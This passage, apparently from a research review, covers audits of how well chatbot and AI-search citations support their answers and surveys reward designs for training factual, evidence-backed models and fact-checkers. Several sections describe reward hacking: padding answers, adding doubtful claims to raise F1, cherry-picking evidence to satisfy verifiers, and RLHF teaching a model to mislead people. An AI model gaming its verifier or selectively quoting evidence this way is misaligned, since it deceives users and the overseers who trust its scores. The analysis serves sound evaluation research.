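Google replied that the study had "serious holes", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*. It objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the official answers were wrong. Neither objection has much bearing on the result about whether the linked pages support the text. A bigger problem for that result is that Oumi checked only the passages Google had highlighted on each page, so it could have missed support elsewhere on the page.

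A newer audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more realistic questions. In September 2026 the researchers sent Google 3,611 health questions written in the style of patients' conversations with a chatbot. They used an earlier version of Oumi's checking model to compare each statement in Google's overviews with the full cited pages. After correcting for the model's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the checkable statements that had citations. One overview told the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

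The correction matters because the checking model was too strict. The researchers checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with 19. In 16 of those cases, they thought the page did support the statement.

The 56.7% figure covers only statements with citations, so it is not citation recall. Factual claims with no citation, which count as failures in citation recall, made up another 20.8% of all statements. Among overviews for questions that the researchers classed as high-risk, 17.6% had no citations at all, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

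Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. A medical answer can give correct advice that its linked pages don't support, or accurately repeat bad advice from a poor page.

A much-reduced version of another 2026 result is that only 46% of 419 links from paid chatbots were valid and supported the answer. The figure comes from a study by the research institute Just Facts, which its president, James Agresti, describes in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). The institute gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude 100 multiple-choice questions about US politics and policy, designed to draw out falsehoods popular on the left or the right. It also told them to list the web addresses they had used. The chatbots gave 74 wrong answers out of 400. Their links had these faults:

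| Fault | Links |
|---|---|
| The page does not exist | 104 |
| The page does not answer the question | 77 |
| The page is unrelated to the subject | 18 |
| The page contradicts the chatbot's answer | 15 |
| The page is false, in Just Facts' judgement | 13 |

That leaves 192 links, or 46%. The rate ranged from 32% for Grok to 57% for ChatGPT. But these percentages count a link only if the page exists, supports the chatbot's answer and is true in Just Facts' judgment. If the 13 pages that Just Facts considered false also supported the chatbots' answers, 205 of the 315 existing pages did so, or 65%. Missing pages therefore account for much of the low score.

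The 46% also warrants caution because Just Facts wrote the questions, decided the correct answers and classified the links, all on politically contested subjects. But it fixed its analysis plan in advance and published the questions, answers and classifications, so others can check its judgements.

Invented links were much rarer, at 1–2% of citations, in the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied. This may be because at least 95% of the citations in those conversations came from search results, whereas Just Facts uploaded a spreadsheet of questions and asked for a list of web addresses. A chatbot that fills in such a list from memory is more likely to make up an address.

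Results can also differ between a chatbot and the model behind it. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, compared ChatGPT with GPT-5.4-mini, a model the researchers accessed through OpenAI's developer interface. In English, ChatGPT cited 641 different websites and the model cited only 21. The model searched the web for only about half of the requests. The differences were much smaller for Google's and Perplexity's systems. Still, an audit of a model alone may not describe the product that people use.

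### What readers do with citations

Most readers don't open the links. The Brussels Times reports on a 2026 UK survey by the Association of Online Publishers, in which 26% of users clicked on a chatbot's sources to verify its answer, compared with 34% for Google's AI search mode and 41% for ordinary search results. The association represents publishers, who lose visitors when people stay with the chatbot's answer. *How the Media is Helping AI Spread Lies*, published in The Contrarian, quotes a much lower Pew Research figure, that 1% of people who received an AI summary clicked on any of its links. The two figures may be compatible, since someone who sometimes checks sources will still leave most of them unopened.

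A source's name can affect whether people believe a chatbot's answer, even if they never open the page. In the UK survey, 90% of users said they would believe an answer if they recognised its source as trustworthy, compared with 10% if they recognised it as untrustworthy. Believing an answer because of its source is reasonable only if the source supports it, and users can't tell that from the name alone.

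Irrelevant citations can also raise trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers more with citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Similarly, users voting in *Search Arena* gave irrelevant citations nearly as much credit as supporting ones.

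Answers with more impressive citations may even be less accurate. In 2026, Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 news questions. It found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so somebody else needs to confirm this result.

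## Training models to back their answers with evidence

Audits check whether evidence supports a chatbot's answer after it has been given. Developers can also build that check into training by rewarding a model more when evidence backs its claims. The earliest systems used people to judge the evidence. Most newer ones use automated verifiers, which are far cheaper, but a model can learn to score well with a verifier without giving better answers.

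### WebGPT and GopherCite

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a search engine. According to Menick and colleagues, who built GopherCite at DeepMind soon afterwards, WebGPT learned from human demonstrations to write queries, search several times for one question and collect short quotations. It wrote an answer from these quotations and linked its claims to them. OpenAI then trained it further on people's preferences between answers. Some demonstrations dodged the question, which gave the model a way to partly abstain.

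GopherCite had a much larger model, with 280 billion parameters, but a simpler way of searching. It worked in five steps:

1. **Retrieval.** The system sends the user's question unchanged to Google and fetches the top pages.
2. **Quotation.** The model reads as much of one page as fits into its input, then writes a short answer followed by a quotation. While it writes the quotation, the software allows only text that appears word for word on the page. The system repeats this with different pages to get up to 64 candidate answers.
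3. **Human comparison.** During development, raters saw pairs of answers with their quotations. They marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true), then chose the better one.
4. **Reward model.** A smaller model learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict the raters' choices, for use both in training and in picking the best candidate.
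5. **Abstention.** If even the best candidate scores below a threshold, the system replies "I don't know."

Raters found the best version's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. Human-written reference answers to the short questions reached 83.5%, but the sample is too small to tell whether that difference is real. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its results on the rest rose to over 90% and 80%, respectively. The threshold for declining is separate from the model, so a developer can change it without retraining.

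The results on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, were much worse. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative when they checked the answers, without the quotations, against a list of correct and incorrect ones. The original model without citations scored about the same (21.2%). When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also relied on a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451* to claim that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books.

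Menick and colleagues trace part of this problem to the requirement that the model quote a source. Hardly anybody publishes a page saying that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the model has nothing to quote for the true answer. They also note that GopherCite could attach only one quotation, although some claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument connecting them. A quotation from one study can look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that other researchers failed to replicate it. Supporting a claim such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would require a list of every president's occupations.

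### Scoring claims automatically

Reinforcement learning needs scores for many thousands of answers, so researchers turned to automatic measures. *FActScore* (2023) splits an answer into atomic claims and calculates the share that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks each claim against Google search results instead. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object that both methods assume evidence could prove or disprove every claim, which is wrong for answers that include advice or opinion. Their measure, VeriScore, scores only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it, and that a reliable outside source could confirm.

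*OpenFActScore* (2025) also lists three assumptions behind FActScore: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source never conflict or overlap. Treating all claims equally can hide dangerous mistakes. If an answer about a medicine gets nineteen details right and the dose wrong, it scores 95%. The assumption that sources don't conflict fails when a system checks claims against the open web.

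A further weakness is that the share of supported claims, called precision, doesn't count what an answer leaves out. *FActScore* itself warns that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts or by refusing more questions. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a measure of recall. If an answer contains S supported and N unsupported claims, and a good answer should contain about K supported ones, then

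- precision P = S / (S + N)
- recall R = min(S/K, 1)
- combined score F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If K is 40, an answer with 30 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision and recall of 0.75, so it scores 0.75. An answer with 10 supported claims and no unsupported ones has perfect precision, but its recall is 0.25, so it scores 0.40. A reward based on precision alone would rank the second answer higher and teach the model to give only its few safest claims.

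The combined score has the opposite weakness. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K). Adding a claim that has probability p of being supported then raises the expected score whenever p is greater than S / (S + N + K), which is half the current score. For the answer that scores 0.75, adding any claim with more than a 37.5% chance of being supported raises the expected score. A model trained to maximise F1 would therefore learn to include some claims that are more likely to be wrong than right.

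Scores also depend heavily on the choice of K. *HalluLens* (2025) lists results for 2024 models, in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64 because it gave less detail. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that models make on each dataset, so its recall measures whether an answer is as long as usual, not whether it covers what the reader needs.

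### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most of the recent methods feed such a score into GRPO. In a group of n answers to one prompt, the advantage of answer i, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Training makes the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A separate penalty, with a strength called β, discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point.

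Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.73, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.67 would give exactly the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny difference into a strong training signal, including one caused by a verifier's mistake. If all four answers score the same, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

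### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore as a reward for Llama-3.1-8B. They first had to speed it up, since the original took about two minutes to check an answer and theirs took under five seconds. (They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

In early experiments, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

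To prevent this, they tried a reward with three parts:

reward = S / (S + N + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · B.

The three parts are, in order, precision, detail and relevance. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The table shows average results on six tests when the researchers switched parts on and off. The last column shows how often a different judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's.

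| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

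A reward that combined precision and detail gave the best results on the factuality measures alone. But answers from the model trained with it lost to the original model's almost two times in three, because the trained model had padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. Adding relevance to the reward lowered precision by a few points and fixed most of the problem, though the padding returned when detail had a high weight.

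Surprisingly, rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed here. This may be because the extra 1 in the formula gives a single correct claim only 0.5 points and thirty correct claims 0.97.

### One point for an answer without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that partial credit rewards padding. An answer with ten claims, one of them false, has a precision of 90%, and adding ten safe claims would raise it to 95%. Their "binary retrieval-augmented reward" gives no partial credit. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and scores it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

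They trained two Qwen3 models this way. In the 8-billion-parameter model's biographies of people, the share of unsupported claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The model mostly dropped false claims, as the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of chatbot answers, fell only from 54.7 to 53.9. The same model scored 42.2 when trained with a VeriScore reward, but that comparison appears to have left out the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to VeriScore to prevent such a loss.

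The binary reward still favours short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 36% of the time. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested different settings, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers with β at 0.001. Raising β to 0.003 kept the model closer to its original behaviour and prevented this.

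Another flaw in the reward is that the verifier checks only for contradictions, so an invented detail earns full credit if none of the retrieved pages mentions the subject. VeriScore has the opposite flaw, since it penalises a true claim if the search finds no support for it. That pushes a model towards claims that are easy to find on the web, and Chen, Asai and colleagues found that their VeriScore-trained model wrote vaguer, more general text.

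### When a model should abstain

For a short question, a model can either answer or say "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues' proposal starts from a confidence threshold and sets the penalty for a wrong answer to match. A developer can also work backwards from a penalty to the threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs w points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − w(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero when p(1 + w) > w, so the model should answer only if

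p > w / (1 + w).

With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so accuracy-only grading rewards guessing. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 3 points raises it to 75%. In the F1 example above, a claim needed only a 37.5% chance of being supported, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.6 points.

The binary reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering can never earn more than abstaining, however sure the model is. The model's only incentive to keep answering is the penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

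This worked fairly well in practice. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the larger Qwen3 model on PopQA, a set of short questions, many of them about obscure facts. The table below shows approximate results per 100 questions. The last two columns give the total score with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
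| Before training | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 | 20.4 | −50.8 |
| After training | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 | 18.0 | −8.8 |

Training removed 44 wrong answers and about two right ones. When told to make its best guess, the model was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the right answers. Yet a leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank the trained model below the original, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument.

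The trained model still guessed too often for many purposes. It was right on only 40.2% of the questions it attempted. If a wrong answer did as much harm as a right one did good, the model would have done better to answer "I don't know" to all 100 questions.

### Leaving out the doubtful parts

Refusing to answer is crude when a long answer would be mostly right. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) took models trained to abstain and tested them on five sets of questions that call for long answers. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 65.6 to 30.2 on VeriScore's F1, which counts a refusal as a complete loss of detail.

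Their alternative, calibration-aware generation, applies the decision to parts of an answer. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore to check the claims in each step and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. They then had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer, removing or toning down whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. They fine-tuned models on the labelled steps and rewritten answers so that the models would learn to label their own steps and act on the labels without a verifier.

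The average F1 rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.6 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B then reached 70.6 after learning from a larger model trained in the same way. The researchers also flipped some of the labels at random to test whether they affected the answers. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter.

After training, the Qwen3 models' final answers were 56–63% shorter. F1 includes recall, a measure of detail, so the rising scores suggest that much of the lost text was wrong or contained no factual claims. But recall stops increasing once an answer has K supported claims, so losing correct claims beyond that number wouldn't lower it.

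Luo and colleagues also retrained the same models with the two rewards from 2025, and the results cast some doubt on the earlier gains. On Qwen3-8B, the VeriScore reward changed the average F1 from 65.6 to 65.2, and the binary reward changed it to 65.8. For biographies, the binary reward raised F1 only from 39.9 to 40.1. If that reward had removed false claims and kept the correct ones, as Chen, Asai and colleagues reported, F1 would have risen clearly. On Llama-3.1-8B, though, both rewards raised the average by more than six points. Researchers often tune a rival method less carefully than their own, and the two groups used different models to judge the answers, so somebody else needs to repeat the comparison.

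### Rewarding reasoning that the evidence supports

The rewards so far judge whether claims are true, or at least whether a search can confirm them. In medicine and law, a user may also need to know that a conclusion follows from the particular documents in the case. Tamo and colleagues designed EvidenceRL for this purpose. For each heart diagnosis, the model receives a patient's record and writes its reasoning along with its answer. The reward is

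format + correctness + 2 × support.

The format score is 1 if software can read the answer's structure. The correctness score measures how well the diagnoses match the reference. To measure support, an entailment model compares the reasoning with each section of the record, such as the physical examination or a scan report. The score for each section is the probability that the section entails the reasoning minus the probability that it contradicts the reasoning, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

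Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on example diagnoses made its answers more accurate but less well supported. EvidenceRL improved both accuracy and support. The model's accuracy score rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of its diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. On bar exam questions, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that the legal text supported rose from 32.8% to 67.6%.

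EvidenceRL gives one reward to a whole piece of reasoning, and GRPO then applies the same advantage to every word in it. Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911 and the physics prize in 1905." The first date is right and the second should be 1903, but training would make both more probable or both less probable. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, call this a credit assignment problem, and their method traces each atomic claim back to the words that express it.

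For each claim, a verifier produces a support score s between −1 (contradicted) and +1 (supported). FARCA then removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and runs the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the verifier probably wasn't relying on that evidence, so its verdict gets a low trust weight q. The advantage for the words of the claim becomes

(1 − q) · A + q · s · |A|,

where A is the advantage of the whole answer. Take an answer with an advantage of +1 that contains a false claim with s = −0.8. If q is 0.7, the advantage for that claim is 0.3 − 0.56 = −0.26, so training makes the false claim less likely while reinforcing the rest. If q is only 0.2, the advantage stays positive at 0.64, because the verdict is too doubtful to reverse it.

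With FARCA, Qwen2.5-3B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 30.4% to 45.4%. Ordinary GRPO, trained on the same data with rewards only for the format and the final answer, reached 42.6%, so most of the gain did not come from checking claims. Training on the maths problems alone reduced the share to 18.1%, so the choice of questions mattered more than the more detailed reward. Tracing claims to their words and weighting the verdicts each added about one point to the average score across four tests. On SimpleQA, a test of hard-to-recall facts, the best score was only 3.6 out of 100.

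The training data and models differ so much between these methods that their headline gains can't be used to rank them:

| Method | Models | Training data | Helpfulness or detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore with relevance (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues) | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 7,000 questions written by a model | 23% more supported claims, and answers slightly preferred to the original's |
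| Binary reward (Chen, Asai and colleagues) | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion | Real chatbot prompts, each with at least three web pages | Fewer than half as many claims in biographies, with general quality almost unchanged (8-billion model) |
| Calibration-aware generation (Luo and colleagues) | Qwen3 and Llama, 3 to 14 billion | 8,000 requests for explanations from an online forum | Answers 56–63% shorter (Qwen3) |
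| EvidenceRL (Tamo and colleagues) | Eight models, 3 to 120 billion | 3,700 heart cases and 954 bar exam questions | Accuracy rose along with support |
| FARCA (Xie and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 and Llama, 3 billion | 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,523 maths problems | Not measured |

### Evidence chosen to please the verifier

A model can also raise its reward by choosing evidence that a verifier will accept, even if that evidence is misleading. GopherCite's reward model, like the raters, received only the quotation and not the rest of the page, so a misleading quotation could score as well as a representative one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found that preference training taught a model to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked evidence.

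EvidenceRL's way of combining scores has a similar weakness. It compares the reasoning with each section of the record, then keeps only the highest score. Suppose one section strongly supports a diagnosis, with a score of 0.9, while three others count against it, with scores of −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4. The reasoning gets a high reward, although the average score is −0.15. Tamo and colleagues also report the average, and using it as the reward would give one-sided reasoning less credit. But many sections of a record are irrelevant to a given diagnosis, and their near-zero scores would dilute the support from the relevant one.

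A verifier's ratings can also depend on style. When Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced the yes/no verdict with a factuality rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in the style that the verifier rated highly. A yes/no verdict is less sensitive to style, and FARCA's trust weights reduce the influence of verdicts that don't depend on the evidence. But neither method shows whether the model ignored better evidence against its claim. To find such evidence, Menick and colleagues suggested training an opposing model to search for quotations that contradict the first model's claims.

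Researchers can miss this kind of exploitation if they test a model with the verifier that trained it. EvidenceRL measures support with the same type of entailment score that it uses as a reward. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore both to label their training data and to measure the results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models to check claims in training and in the final test, but both checks followed VeriScore's procedure. They acknowledge that their model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks and that no people checked the answers because of the cost, which they estimate at about $4 per answer. At that price, checking a sample of 250 answers would cost $1,000.

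## Training models to search for evidence and reach a verdict

Apart from WebGPT, none of the models above learned to search for evidence. Their evidence came with the question, or a separate program fetched it. A model that has to find its own evidence faces a sequence of decisions. Here is how they might go for the claim "Napoleon was short for a Frenchman of his time":

1. What to ask. The claim is a comparison, so it needs two numbers: Napoleon's height, and the height of the average Frenchman around 1800.
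2. Where to search. A biography should give Napoleon's height, and a historical study of army recruits should give the average.
3. What to keep. The biography says that he was 5 feet 2 inches tall, and the study puts the average at roughly 165 cm. The system keeps these two passages and drops a page of jokes about his height.
4. Whether to search again. In English units, 5 feet 2 inches is 157 cm, so the claim looks true. The system now searches for evidence against it, and finds that the biography used French inches, which were longer. Napoleon was about 168 cm tall.
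5. Which verdict to give. The claim is refuted.

A system that stopped after its first searches would have answered "supported" and cited a genuine biography.

Some searches can't begin until an earlier one has succeeded. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, illustrate this with the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. To check it, a system has to find that Mira founded Acme, then that she was born in Alder, then that Alder is in France. The passage about Alder shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search using only the claim's wording may miss it.

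### AVeriTeC

To train such a system, researchers need claims with known verdicts and a record of how people reached them. For *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 real claims from articles by 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, an annotator wrote questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. A second annotator then chose a verdict using only the questions and answers. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated the process, and the researchers discarded claims that still caused disagreement.

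The four labels are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last covers both disagreement between sources and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. Journalists mostly choose dubious claims to check, so 61% of the 500 claims in the development set (the part researchers use for most comparisons) are refuted. A program that always answered "refuted" would be 61% accurate.

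The AVeriTeC score gives a system a point only if its verdict is right and its evidence is similar enough to the annotators'. It pairs the system's questions and answers with theirs and measures how similar the wording is with a formula called METEOR. The average similarity must be at least 0.25. This guards against rewarding a correct verdict backed by false evidence. In one case, ChatGPT correctly accepted a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens but invented a statement from the US Department of Agriculture to support it.

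Word similarity is a poor measure of evidence, though. When two people annotated the same claims independently, their questions and answers had an average similarity of only 0.22, below the threshold. One annotator might check a claim about drinking in South Africa by looking up the country's rank in Africa, and another by looking up the litres of alcohol per person.

For this reason, scores from different years of the AVeriTeC contest aren't comparable. The 2024 winner scored 63%, according to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In 2025 the organisers replaced METEOR with a language model that judges the evidence, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains, and limited systems to a minute per claim. That year's winner scored 33%. Another entry scored 20%, but under the old scoring it would have beaten the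 winner by 49% to 41%, according to the results in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025).

### Rewarding good questions

If a model gets a reward only for the right verdict, it can't tell whether a failure came from a bad question, a bad search or a misreading. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, address this with ProFact, which rewards intermediate steps. The model first writes up to five questions about the claim. It then searches for each one, reads the top three results, and either searches again or writes an answer. When it has answered every question, it gives a verdict. The total reward is

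match(questions) + match(questions with answers) + verdict,

where "match" is the METEOR similarity to the annotators' work and the verdict earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise.

ProFact makes eight attempts at each claim and compares their scores using GRPO. If all eight reach the wrong verdict on Napoleon, a reward based only on the verdict gives every attempt zero, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. ProFact's reward also depends on the questions asked, so an attempt with questions about both heights might score 0.8 and one with questions about Napoleon's battles 0.2. Training then makes the better questions more likely.

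The table shows results on the development set for two of the four models tested. InFact follows a fixed series of prompts. HerO writes an imaginary fact-checking article and searches for text that resembles it.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy | AVeriTeC score | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFact | 14.8% | 8.5% | 55.1% | 31.5% |
| HerO | 61.0% | 43.4% | 69.2% | 44.4% |
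| ProFact, verdict reward only | 64.6% | 34.4% | 64.2% | 35.4% |
| ProFact | 68.8% | 47.8% | 70.3% | 46.4% |

The rewards for intermediate steps clearly helped. Part of the increase in the AVeriTeC score may only mean that the model learned to phrase things like the annotators, because the reward and the score use the same similarity measure. But accuracy, which doesn't depend on phrasing, rose by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points across the four models.

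ProFact's advantage over other systems is less certain. With Qwen3-8B, it judged about five more claims correctly out of 500 than HerO did. HerO and InFact also do better with larger models. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists accuracies on the same development set of 75.2% for HerO with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 72.4% for InFact with GPT-4o. ProFact works well with small models and is fast. With Qwen3-8B, it took 22 seconds per claim, compared with 288 for InFact. It searched a stored collection of roughly 1,000 web articles for each claim, so these results don't show how it would do on the live web.

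### Rewarding the right passages

Veri-R1, an earlier method, rewards a model for ending up with the right evidence, whatever questions it asked. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained small models by online reinforcement learning, meaning that the model ran its own searches during training, up to three per claim. Its final answer contains a verdict and a list of passages. The reward, again used with GRPO, is

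2 · w · verdict + (correct passages chosen) / (all passages chosen or correct) + format.

The verdict and format terms are each 1 or 0. The weight w is 1 if the model found every correct passage, 0.5 if it found more than half, and 0 otherwise. If the correct label is "not enough information", w is always 1.

For example, suppose a claim depends on two passages. A model that reaches the right verdict and cites both, plus an irrelevant one, scores 2 + 2/3 + 1 = 3.67. If it reaches the same verdict but finds only one of the two, it scores 0 + 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, because one passage alone isn't enough to justify the verdict.

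He and colleagues tested the trained model on FEVER, a dataset of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-3B gave the right verdict with exactly the right evidence for 19.0% of claims before training and 49.1% afterwards, compared with 41.1% for GPT-4o. The share of right verdicts, regardless of evidence, rose only from 62.8% to 69.6%, so the model mainly got better at finding and citing evidence. When He and colleagues supplied the evidence during training instead of making the model search for it, the model reached only 30.1% on the stricter measure.

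Refuted claims remained the hardest in most of the tests, since a model has to find a passage that contradicts the claim, not just one about the same subject. The tests were also easier than the original datasets, because He and colleagues kept only the roughly 70% of claims that GPT-4o judged perfectly when given the evidence. This removed mislabelled claims, but probably some difficult ones as well.

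Veri-R1's reward needs a complete list of the correct passages, which is feasible for a fixed copy of Wikipedia but not for the open web, where many pages could settle the same claim. ProFact's reward accepts any page that leads to a similar answer. Neither method separately rewards searching for evidence against a claim, so a model learns to do this only if the annotators' questions or passages require it.

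### Learning from a teacher that knows the answers

Chatbots often give answers with dozens of claims. Systems such as SAFE check each one separately and search for much the same information again and again. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a model to check a whole answer in one process:

1. It lists the atomic claims and marks each with its subject and a confidence level: high, medium or low.
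2. It groups claims about the same subject.
3. If its confidence in every claim in a group is high, it judges them without searching. Otherwise, it makes one search for the group.
4. It sums up the search results in a one-sentence memo, which stays in its input so that it can use the evidence again.
5. It labels each claim supported or unsupported.

For an answer about Marie Curie, one search on her Nobel Prizes might settle the dates of both and whether she was the first person to win two.

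Correct labels alone would not show a model when to search or what to search for. Zheng and colleagues therefore used Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, as a teacher. They gave it the correct claims and labels and told it to write out the whole process, with real searches, without revealing that it knew the answers. They rejected transcripts that had a wrong label, broke the format, used more than eight searches or mentioned the answer key. They then trained smaller models to imitate the remaining 1,447 transcripts without showing those models the answer key.

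Zheng and colleagues report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. If 80% of claims are supported, a system that labels every claim "supported" is 80% accurate. Its F1 is 0.89 for "supported" but 0 for "unsupported", so its macro F1 is 0.44.

With Qwen3-8B, EAVer reached a macro F1 of 0.73 on the test data from *VeriFastScore* and 0.74 on FaStFact-Bench, a set labelled by people and not used in training. The best scores from other search-based methods were 0.71 and 0.69. EAVer averaged 3.14 searches per answer, about 80% fewer than the 15.62 of VeriFastScore's verifier, which made the fewest searches of the other methods. SAFE made 107. On FaStFact-Bench, EAVer made 4.1 searches per answer with all three parts of its method, 7.7 without the confidence check, 6.4 without grouping and 5.7 without memos. Removing any one part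 also lowered macro F1 by about 0.02.

Before training, Qwen3-8B accepted about 89% of unsupported claims on both tests. EAVer reduced this to 42% and 36%, still far too high for a system people might rely on. Some of these errors come from misreading the evidence. Zheng and colleagues took 794 attempts in which the model had found enough evidence but given wrong labels, corrected only the labels, and trained the model to prefer the corrected versions. For Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the share of unsupported claims it accepted from 38.5% to 34.2%.

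The confidence levels were also unreliable. EAVer correctly judged 85% of high-confidence claims, 80% of low-confidence claims and only 67% of medium-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because medium-confidence claims lead to vague searches. Another possible reason is that the teacher could choose its confidence levels using information about which claims were wrong, whereas the student has only the claim.

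Imitation worked much better here than in He and colleagues' experiments, where fine-tuning on GPT-4o's transcripts raised the stricter FEVER result only from 19.0% to 19.9%. The answer key and strict filtering may explain the difference, but the tasks and models differ too. EAVer's task is simpler in that its "unsupported" label covers both refuted claims and claims without enough evidence. A chatbot that relied on EAVer couldn't tell a user whether a claim was false or merely unconfirmed.

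### Knowledge, search and curated evidence

Models make poor fact-checkers when they rely on memory. In *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2020), BERT without retrieval reached 49% accuracy on FEVER, compared with 68–77% for the best systems that retrieved evidence.

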